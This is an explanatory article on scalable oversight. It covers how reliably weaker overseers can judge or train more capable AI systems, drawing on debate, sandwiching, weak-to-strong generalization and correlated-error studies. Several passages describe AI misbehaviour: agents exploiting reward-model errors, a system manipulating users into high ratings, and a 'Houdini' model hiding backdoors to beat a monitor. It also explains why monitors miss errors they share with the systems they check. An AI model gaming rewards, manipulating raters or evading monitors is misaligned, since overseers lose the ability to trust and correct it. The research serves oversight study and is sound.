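# Oversight Reliability and the Capability Gap Between Overseer and Overseen AI

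## What it means to oversee a more capable system

To oversee an AI system is to train it, check its work or judge its answers. The overseer may be a person or another AI system. In ordinary machine learning, the overseer usually knows the task better than the system does. For example, people who can read handwriting label the digits from which a program learns to read it. This arrangement becomes less dependable once the overseen system is the more capable of the two, and researchers call the problem of supervising such a system *scalable oversight*. Part of the problem is estimating how likely oversight is to succeed at a given *capability gap*, meaning how much more capable the overseen system is than the overseer on some stated scale. *Oversight reliability* is the probability, under stated conditions, that the overseer reaches the right verdict or produces the intended behaviour.

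A mathematical experiment in February 2026 gives a small example of the difficulty. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes how the First Proof team, a group of mathematicians, took ten lemmas (intermediate steps towards larger theorems) from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies and anyone else one week to prove them. OpenAI wrote in its *First Proof submissions* that it had at first thought its model's proof of the second problem was likely correct, but withdrew that judgement after the team's official commentary and further analysis from the mathematical community. Other entrants did worse. Scientific American described the vast bulk of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense", which experts would need days to vet. Although the full proof of problem 2 was there to read, a reviewer without specialists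 to consult might well have approved it.

### The two jobs of an overseer

An overseer can supply the training signal (the labels, scores or preferences that training turns into behaviour) and can also check finished work, either before someone relies on it or while the system is running. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes AI overseers for both jobs, as a judge or reward model during training and as a monitor after deployment, because people cannot affordably review every action of a powerful system. But cheap AI judges will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee, so this design creates a capability gap whether or not any system has yet surpassed people.

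A checker who passes a bad proof lets one bad proof through, but a trainer who rewards it teaches the system to write more like it, and further training pushes the system toward whatever else the trainer wrongly rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a demonstration of this in Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. The experimenters froze a reward model, a network that stands in for the user's approval, and trained a new agent against it. As training went on, the agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real game score fell sharply, because the agent had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. An overseer who judges a random sample of answers well can therefore do much worse on answers from a system trained against her verdicts.

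### Why reliability might fall as the gap widens

An overseer cannot reject an error she does not recognise. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with the board game Go. If AlphaZero, a program far stronger than human players, shows us a move, we cannot judge it unless we are roughly as strong. A weaker player who approves whatever looks sensible will approve some bad moves and reject some brilliant ones, and both errors probably become more common the further the program's play departs from her own.

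More time may not make a human overseer's feedback reliable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates tractable problems, such as carelessness and haste, from fundamental ones. One of the fundamental problems it lists is that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. The survey also expects this feedback to be biased in unknown ways, which is worse than random noise. Asking more people averages out noise, but raters with the same blind spot will all miss the same error.

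### Checking and producing

The case for optimism starts from tasks where checking an answer is far easier than producing one. Someone asked for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may spend several minutes trying divisors, but she can check the answer 83 and 97 with a single multiplication. The difference becomes extreme for a well-chosen number of several hundred digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find its factors on an ordinary computer, but a laptop can multiply them instantly. The capability gap makes no difference on this task because the multiplication is the same whether a schoolchild or a superintelligence found the factors, and neither can make a wrong pair pass the check by being clever or persuasive.

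In complexity theory, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. Irving and colleagues use them as an analogy for tasks that people can do and tasks that people can only judge. Leike and colleagues base their research programme on a related assumption, that for many tasks we care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Their example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, which can take exponential time with known algorithms, although anyone can check a proposed trip quickly.

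The analogy covers only problems whose answers come with something to check, and many answers don't. Leike and colleagues exempt yes-or-no questions, because an overseer given only a "yes" must still work out the answer herself. They argue that requiring the system to explain its answer restores the overseer's advantage, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That seems right about effort, but it doesn't follow that the evaluation is reliable. The First Proof entries consisted entirely of explanations, and many were wrong in ways that took experts to see.

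It is also harder to confirm that work has no flaws than to confirm a single flaw. If someone points to a flaw in a program, a reviewer can often confirm it in a minute, but the claim that the program has no flaws covers every possible input. In the notation of Irving and colleagues, a judge *H* who checks a proposed answer *x* to a question *q* can settle statements of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some answer passes the check. The claim that some answer survives every objection has the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *y* ranges over all the objections, and is one level higher in the complexity hierarchy. Approving a piece of work usually means something closer to this harder claim.

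Long-term plans are near the opposite extreme from factoring, where answers are easy to check. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy as an example of a task "beyond human scale". No single person can make sense of all the relevant observations. She could perhaps judge a policy by watching economic growth for several years, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. In practice trainers use a short-term proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that maximises it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Leike and colleagues list other features that make a task too hard for an unaided person to judge: very technical material such as machine code, complexity such as that of a corporate computer network, and delayed effects such as those of introducing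 a new gene into an ecosystem. Most real work is easier to check than these cases but harder than factoring, so a figure for oversight reliability means little unless the task is specified.

### Help for the overseer, and where the idea came from

The overseer need not work alone, and much of the research concerns what help she should have. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) used "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system when careful evaluation takes too long to do often. The user of a cleaning robot could judge its work by inspecting the office for a few hours, but she can't do so for every training example, so she relies on quick checks, such as looking for visible dirt on the floor. In 2018, three papers addressed the harder case in which the overseer can't judge the work directly at all. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two systems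 argue against each other before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and copies of the current system answer them. The system then trains on the combined answer, which should be modestly better than what it could have produced alone. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which systems that have learned simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next system. For example, to train a system to write novels, the user would first train assistants that summarise plots and check grammar.

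All three were supported mostly by argument at that stage. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-coded program in place of the human, and wrote that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can break interesting real tasks into parts. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes would grow or shrink when it helped train the next.

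### Testing oversight before superhuman systems exist

Testing oversight requires someone who knows the right answer, and there may be no such person when the system outperforms every expert. Researchers get around this by studying a less capable system with an even less capable overseer, so that someone else can still check the answers.

One way to study oversight of a more capable system is to let a weak model stand in for the human. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and a modified training objective, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, well above the supervisor but below what GPT-4 can do. Researchers score such results by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the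 supervisor's performance and the strong model's full capability that the trained model closes. The design lets experimenters vary the capability gap by choosing a different pair of models. Its weakness is that a small language model may not make the same mistakes as a person.

*Sandwiching* keeps humans as the overseers. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned it into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model by training it, questioning it or using any other method that doesn't rely on experts or their writing. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts grade the result. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get a language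 model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. First Proof somewhat resembled this design by accident, because the people who wrote the problems had their own proofs and could correct anyone who had judged too generously.

In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues recruited only ten people, five for each of two multiple-choice tests. MMLU consists largely of exam questions up to professional level. QuALITY asks about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Participants could question a chat model that was often wrong.

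| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Expert estimate (no time limit for QuALITY) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided, which is roughly what has to be true for scalable oversight to be possible. I would not conclude much more than that from the numbers, and neither did the experimenters. They used answer keys in place of experts. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, feedback that no overseer of a superhuman system will have. They also excluded two of the ten participants, who had beaten the model unaided, so that the rest would be weaker than the model, as the sandwiching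 design requires.

The confidence results are less encouraging than the accuracy results. On MMLU, access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%. Their combined vote gave its maximum confidence of 99% to 84 answers, but only 81% of those were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them, and an overseer in that position doesn't know which of her verdicts to distrust.

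Sandwiching is also limited by its reliance on experts. It aims to find a method that non-experts could apply correctly on the first attempt, with nobody to grade them, but experts can confirm that a method meets this standard only on tasks where they still outperform the model.

### Why the question is practical now

People already do slightly worse than AI models on some oversight tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) tested human raters and AI models on 3,957 safety-relevant items, such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by an AI agent. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the main comparison model was right on 65.3%. The raters were online workers rather than specialists, but the team had deliberately picked datasets on which models often fail, so the comparison probably favors the people.

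The volume of AI output also makes oversight harder. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google, which people or other systems then have to review. They track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It is separate from the capability gap and can widen merely because systems produce work faster than reviewers can read it. They don't claim to know whether automation will widen or narrow the oversight gap. Automated research may leave people without the ground-level knowledge they need to spot errors, but it also produces detailed logs and could speed up the development of better monitoring tools.

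Engineers in other dangerous fields work to numerical limits. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites American limits of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation for a nuclear reactor. The paper sets out to estimate a failure rate for oversight as well. This requires putting the capability gap and oversight reliability on definite scales, measuring reliability at several gaps and fitting a curve to the results. The curve can then inform a plan, such as whether to cross a wide gap in one step or through a chain in which each system, once successfully overseen, oversees the next. Someone still has to decide how far to trust the curve at gaps where nobody has been able to check it.

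## Measuring the gap and measuring reliability

Which of two AI systems counts as more capable can depend on how capability is measured. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used small language models to supervise larger ones, the students, on 15 language tasks. The supervisor was weaker by size in all twelve pairs, with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) against the student's 7 to 9 billion. But each supervisor had already learned the task from correct answers. The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, while the students averaged 75.1% before learning from them.

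### Scales for the gap

Researchers often describe a gap by parameter count or by training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. When developers publish these figures, they are available before any testing, but they don't account for data quality or training method. In the model list Engels and colleagues used, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters has a general rating of 1192, and Alibaba's Qwen 2 with 72 billion has 1187, a difference within the margin of error. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, pairs a weak model of 0.5 billion parameters with a strong one of 4 billion. The two also come from different generations of the Qwen family, so the eightfold difference in size probably understates the capability gap.

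The gap can also be measured by how often each system solves problems alone, which is closer to the task. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's capability by its pass rate, the probability that a single attempt at a problem is right, estimated from 64 attempts per problem. If the overseer solves 55% of a problem set alone and the overseen system solves 75%, the gap is 20 points. This figure depends heavily on the problems. On an easy set, both systems score near 100% and the gap disappears. The same difference in points can also represent very different reductions in errors. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of them. Measuring a pass rate requires an answer key, which nobody will have for a superhuman system's hardest work.

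A general Elo rating needs no answer key. The ratings of 1192 and 1187 come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The Elo method, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns the results of many contests into one rating per player. Engels and colleagues use Arena ratings as a measure of general capability but call them imperfect, because voters may favor answers they like over correct ones. They suspect this explains some odd results among their weaker models. The scale has no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predicted results of contests unchanged, so only differences between ratings from the same pool are meaningful.

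Composite indices pool scores from many benchmarks. The best known is probably Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, reports capability gaps in ECI points, with medians from 3.09 in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. Such an index is less sensitive to the quirks of any one test. But two systems with the same index can differ widely on the skill that a particular oversight task needs, and a gap of ten ECI points doesn't correspond to any particular chance of catching an error.

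No formula converts a gap on one of these scales into a gap on another without further assumptions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, shows that even a simple test score depends on assumptions. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its ability, an effect of how the question is worded, and random noise. Unless the wording effects average out over natural variations, no amount of testing can separate ability from wording. Theories of capability that make different assumptions about this give results that can't be compared directly. The safest practice is probably to report both systems' results on a general scale, so that others can place them, and each system's solo solve rate on the task itself.

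### Gaps in reasoning, information, time and compute

An overseer can be as intelligent as the AI it oversees and still be at a disadvantage because it has less information. In the debate game of Engels and colleagues, some questions concern an article that the debaters can read and the judge can't. If the judge were a copy of the debater, the capability gap would be zero on every scale above, but the judge would still be at a disadvantage.

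The participants in Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY trial instead lacked time, since five minutes was not enough to read the story. Paying them to read for longer would presumably have closed most of the gap between their unaided score and the expert estimate.

For AI systems, compute plays the role of time. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts. The model is therefore far more capable with ten attempts than with one, provided something can identify the successful attempt. Experimenters decide how many attempts the overseer and the overseen model each get. In the Backdoor Code game of Engels and colleagues, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. The attacker has up to five attempts to produce a working fault, and the inspector's verdict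 is the majority of five separate judgements. The two models' general ratings don't account for these allowances.

A reasoning gap is what remains when the overseer has the same material and enough time. The type of gap in an experiment matters because help that works on one may do little for another. A debater can help a judge who hasn't read a story by quoting the relevant paragraph, but quoting gives no new information to a judge who has a whole proof and can't follow it. Success with hidden texts is therefore weak evidence about success with proofs, which more closely resemble oversight of a system that reasons better than its overseer.

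### From rating points to win probabilities

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a contest between a Guard (the overseer) and a Houdini (the system trying to defeat oversight). If the Guard's rating at the game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the probability that the Guard wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The power of ten in this formula is the odds against the Guard. When the ratings are equal, it is 10⁰ = 1, or even odds. Each 400-point increase in the Houdini's lead multiplies the odds by ten. The base of ten and the divisor of 400 are chess conventions with no special significance for AI.

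| Houdini's lead (Elo points) | Odds against the Guard | Guard's win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 36% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 24% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 9% |

These conversions hold only for *domain Elo*, which measures skill at the oversight game itself. Engels and colleagues fit two domain ratings for each model in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, to the observed win rates. A 400-point gap in general Elo means that Arena voters would prefer the weaker model's answer about 9% of the time. That figure is not the weaker model's chance of successfully overseeing the stronger one, which depends on how general capability translates into skill as Guard and as Houdini. The models in the study range from 1103 to 1377 in general Elo, a maximum gap of 274 points.

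The formula also assumes that one number per role is enough. A Guard with 100 more points has 1.78 times better odds against every Houdini, whoever built it. The formula can't represent a Guard that is good at catching most systems but bad at catching the tricks of its own model family. That Guard's rating will average over the two cases, so it will understate the Guard's odds against most systems and overstate them against its own family.

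### Measures of reliability

The *acceptance rate* is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and the *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that she rejects. Zhou and colleagues report both, under the names true positive rate and true negative rate, along with their average, *balanced accuracy*. Averaging the two rates keeps an overseer from scoring well by accepting everything. If 90% of the answers are right, such an overseer is right 90% of the time, but her balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing at random.

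Two overseers with the same balanced accuracy can still differ in how many wrong answers they approve. An overseer with an acceptance rate of 95% and a detection rate of 55% has a balanced accuracy of 75%, the same as one with 75% on both. Out of 100 wrong answers, the first approves 45 and the second approves 25. If rejecting good work only wastes time while approving bad work does lasting harm, the second is the better overseer.

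Measured reliability also depends on the test set. Zhou and colleagues show their verifiers eight answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where the model produced enough of each. Real systems seldom produce such an even mix, so an overseer's accuracy in use will differ from the laboratory figure even if the overseer accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones at the same rates. Small scoring conventions also affect the result. Zhou and colleagues count an unusable verdict as half an acceptance, while other researchers count a tied vote as an error.

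*Win probability* measures something different, because in most oversight games the opponent is trying to win. An overseer who catches 90% of honest mistakes may catch far fewer deliberate ones. The Guard can also win without detecting anything. In Backdoor Code, Houdini loses regardless of the Guard's verdict if it fails five times to produce a working fault, so the Guard's win rate partly measures Houdini's incompetence. Chance levels also differ between games. Engels and colleagues point out that a debate judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, while random players almost never win their other games. A 50% win probability is therefore no better than chance in debate, but may be respectable in other games.

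| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | If the answer is right, how likely is the overseer to accept it? |
| Detection rate | If the answer is wrong, how likely is she to reject it? |
| Balanced accuracy | How well does she tell right from wrong when both are equally common? |
| Win probability | How often does she prevail against an opponent trying to beat her? |
| PGR | How much of the possible improvement did training on weak labels deliver? |

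*Performance gap recovered* (PGR) applies when an overseer (the supervisor) trains a system (the student) instead of checking its answers. It is calculated from three accuracies on the same test: the supervisor's, the student's after the supervisor trains it, and a ceiling, which is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels.

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A value of 0 means the student performs only as well as its supervisor, and 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The value is negative if the student performs worse than the supervisor.

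Suppose a supervisor with 60% accuracy trains two students, the second more capable than the first.

| | First student | Stronger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Student's accuracy after weak training | 70% | 74% |
| Ceiling with correct labels | 80% | 90% |
| PGR | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Shortfall from the ceiling | 10 points | 16 points |

In this experiment, whether oversight degrades as the gap widens depends on the measure. Accuracy rose by 4 points, so oversight did not degrade if only right answers matter. By PGR it degraded slightly, because the supervisor brought out a smaller share of the possible gain. By the shortfall, which grew from 10 points to 16, it degraded a good deal. A paper that reports only one of these measures can make the trend look good or bad. For safety, the shortfall deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it measures how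 much of the system's ability the overseer has failed to direct at the intended task.

PGR is also unstable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a one-point change in accuracy moves PGR by 0.5. A PGR value also doesn't depend only on the training method. Wen and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached at best 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences, while AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97. When the team tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production model, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

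The choice of ceiling is also open to dispute. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the supervisors averaged 79.2%, the students they trained 82.5%, and the same students trained on correct labels 86.3%, giving a PGR of about 0.46. But the supervisors correctly answered some questions that even the students trained on correct labels got wrong. If the ceiling is the share of questions that at least one of the two gets right, it rises to 89.2% and PGR drops to 0.33, with no change in the student's performance. That ceiling is probably too high, because some of the supervisors' extra right answers were luck. The tasks offered only two options, and about a tenth of a model's answers flipped when it was trained on a different random half of the data.

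### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

Two overseer-system pairs with the same gap can differ greatly in reliability, because reliability depends on which questions the overseer gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a system correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The overseer would get 70 right by herself, and she accepts an answer when it matches her own. The gap is 10 points whether their mistakes overlap only by chance or as much as possible.

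| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| System's 20 errors that the overseer also makes | 6 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 87.5% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 0% |
| Questions on which the two agree | 62 | 90 |

An overseer that makes the same mistakes as the system agrees with it more often and catches none of its errors. Without an answer key, the higher agreement would look like the better result.

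Goel and colleagues measure this overlap by asking how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies would lead us to expect:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Independent mistakes give κ = 0, and shared mistakes give κ = (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.74. Dividing by the largest possible agreement above chance keeps two accurate models from being scored as similar merely because both are usually right.

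Their own version, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), adapts the formula to multiple-choice questions. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, but CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as nearly alike. Observed agreement is the probability, averaged over the questions, that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement assumes that the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

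Goel and colleagues tested how similarity changes with capability by sorting 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy on two collections of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both collections and in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. Question difficulty explained little of the rise. The rise was steeper among models given extra training to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that stage.

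They also found that models judge less reliably when they tend to make the same mistakes as the model being judged. Nine models marked the free-text answers of others as right or wrong without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. In training, students gained more from supervisors unlike themselves, though the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. This result covers only pairs in which supervision already worked fairly well, because the team had dropped three smaller supervisors after some students got worse under them. All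 these findings are correlations, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its capability.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence for the trend. It looked at 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. The paper also used models' own answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had missed. A study that uses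 a weaker model to grade a stronger one will therefore tend to understate the gap between them.

None of this establishes that a weak overseer shares the mistakes of a much stronger system. Goel and colleagues' trend comes from comparing models of similar accuracy, whereas oversight often pairs models of very different accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared AI judges choosing the better of two responses. Three frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.56, while the average between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was 0.07. Part of that drop follows from the difference in accuracy. The frontier judges averaged 89% and the small ones 66%, and with error rates that far apart the correlation can't exceed about 0.49. But 0.07 is still low, which suggests that a less capable overseer may at least have different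 blind spots. These differences didn't make up for the small judges' lower accuracy when the judges voted together. The three frontier judges were right on 93.3% of pairs, and a larger panel that included the small judges was right on 91.5%.

A single similarity figure can also mislead. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the same level of agreement can reflect very different error correlations, depending on how often the agents approve items. It recommends estimating the correlation separately for good and bad items. The bad items matter more for an overseer, because she will approve any error that she and the overseen AI both make.

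### What a reported result should state

Anyone who reports a figure for oversight reliability should give:

- the exact systems on both sides, the gap between them on a named scale, and each one's solo solve rate on the task;
- what the overseer lacked besides skill, such as a text, time or extra attempts;
- acceptance and detection rates separately, with the share of right answers in the test set and the score that guessing would earn;
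- for training results, the supervisor's, student's and ceiling accuracies as well as PGR, and how the researchers obtained the ceiling;
- whether the overseen system was trying to deceive the overseer, and whether its own failures count as wins for oversight;
- how often the overseer makes the same mistakes as the overseen system, measured on the answers that are wrong;
- the margin of error, counted over questions and not over votes. Hossain and colleagues found that ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 carried only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and in up to 28% of their comparisons a significant difference disappeared once they stopped counting every vote as separate evidence.

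## Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

An overseer who trains a system on her labels passes on her mistakes along with her knowledge. If the system copied her labels perfectly, it would be exactly as accurate as she is, however capable it was before training. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that strong models usually become more accurate than their weak supervisors. Their paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out an experiment that later studies still adapt or use as a baseline.

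### The 2023 experiment

The experiment uses pretrained models, which have learned from a large body of text but have not yet had training on the task in question. *Fine-tuning* is the further training that fits such a model to one task. The steps are:

1. Split a dataset with known answers in half, and fine-tune a small model on the first half with the correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor.
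2. Have the supervisor label the second half, which it has not seen. On the language tasks its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the answer is "yes".
3. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels instead of the correct answers.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling.
5. Test all three on new questions and compute PGR from their accuracies.

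All the models shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining data, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the effect of model size differed between the three kinds of task.

| | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Larger supervisor, same student | Larger student, same supervisor |
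|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more across small gaps | Rises | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1 | Stays low | Stays low |

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The team converted every task to yes-or-no form, for example by asking whether a proposed answer to a science question was correct. These tasks gave the most encouraging result, because larger students recovered a larger share of the distance even though the capability gap was wider.

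In the chess task, the model saw the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to produce the best next move. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap, and their accuracy levelled off as the gap grew, so the team tried crossing it in several smaller steps. Some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, because the weak labels had suppressed skill the model already had.

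Reward modelling, which here means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, is the closest of the three tasks to what overseers do in practice. On the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, PGR almost never exceeded 0.2, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 when the team first trained the student to generate the conversations, without showing which replies people had preferred. Some of that gain may have come from the replies, because people or stronger models had written some of them.

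### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it disagrees with the supervisor, including when the supervisor is wrong. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for standing by its own view. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which here became

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own verdict).

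CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from a target. The student's "own verdict" is its current probability rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two targets. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1, then with α at 0.75 the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Plain fine-tuning would have pulled the student down to 0.3, but with the new loss it still clearly favours "yes".

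This change raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. For small students, the new loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, presumably because their own predictions were less often right.

A practical limit of the method is its cutoff for rounding, which the team set so that half of each batch of examples counted as "yes", rather than fixing it at 0.5. This was reasonable because they had balanced the datasets, but they note that such balancing is feasible only when there are few possible answers. A more basic concern is that the loss reinforces the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong. It helps when the student is more accurate than its supervisor, but on tasks where nobody has the correct answers, an overseer can't easily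 tell whether the student is.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

The usual explanation for why a strong student can outperform its weak supervisor has two parts. The student already has some internal representation of the right concept, so the labels only need to indicate which concept the supervisor wants. The student also doesn't learn the supervisor's errors that follow no simple pattern.

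Burns and colleagues tested the idea about representations with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's internal activity. On a selection of the language tasks, probes trained on correct answers reached 72% accuracy on the original strong models, while full fine-tuning on correct answers reached 82%. After the team fine-tuned the strong models on weak labels, probes trained on correct answers reached 78%. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the models' internal activity. These models' own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probes, so the models were not fully using that information.

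The pattern of a supervisor's errors affects what a student learns from its labels. Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its errors fall at random. A student that answers every question correctly will agree with 70% of the labels, and no other simple rule will agree with more, so training pushes the student towards the right answers. Now suppose the supervisor's errors are all on the longest 30% of questions. The rule "give the right answer, but reverse it on long questions" agrees with every label. A capable student can learn that rule, and it will then be no more accurate than its supervisor.

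The team's tests with artificial labels support this. When they flipped correct answers at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's, students ended up far more accurate than the labels. When they built supervisors from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake, students were little more accurate than their supervisors. In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's answer, so the student could match the labels by reading it. PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

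That last result deserves more attention than the headline figures because, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained on a great deal of human writing may easily predict a human overseer's mistakes. Their student models had not been trained specifically to imitate small language models, and the larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisors' errors than the smaller ones did. A superhuman system trained on human text might be much better at imitating people, so the 2023 results may overstate how well it would generalise from human labels.

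Longer training also makes the student copy more of the supervisor's errors. In reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling, but finding that point required the correct answers.

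### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned part of this explanation into a theorem. It concerns tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. They define the *misfit* as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's once training is over, and they measure each model's error against the truth in the same way. Under their assumptions,

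error of student ≤ error of supervisor − misfit.

The student's error is therefore lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, the amount by which the student fails to imitate the supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. If the student imitates the supervisor perfectly, the misfit is zero and the student does no better than the supervisor.

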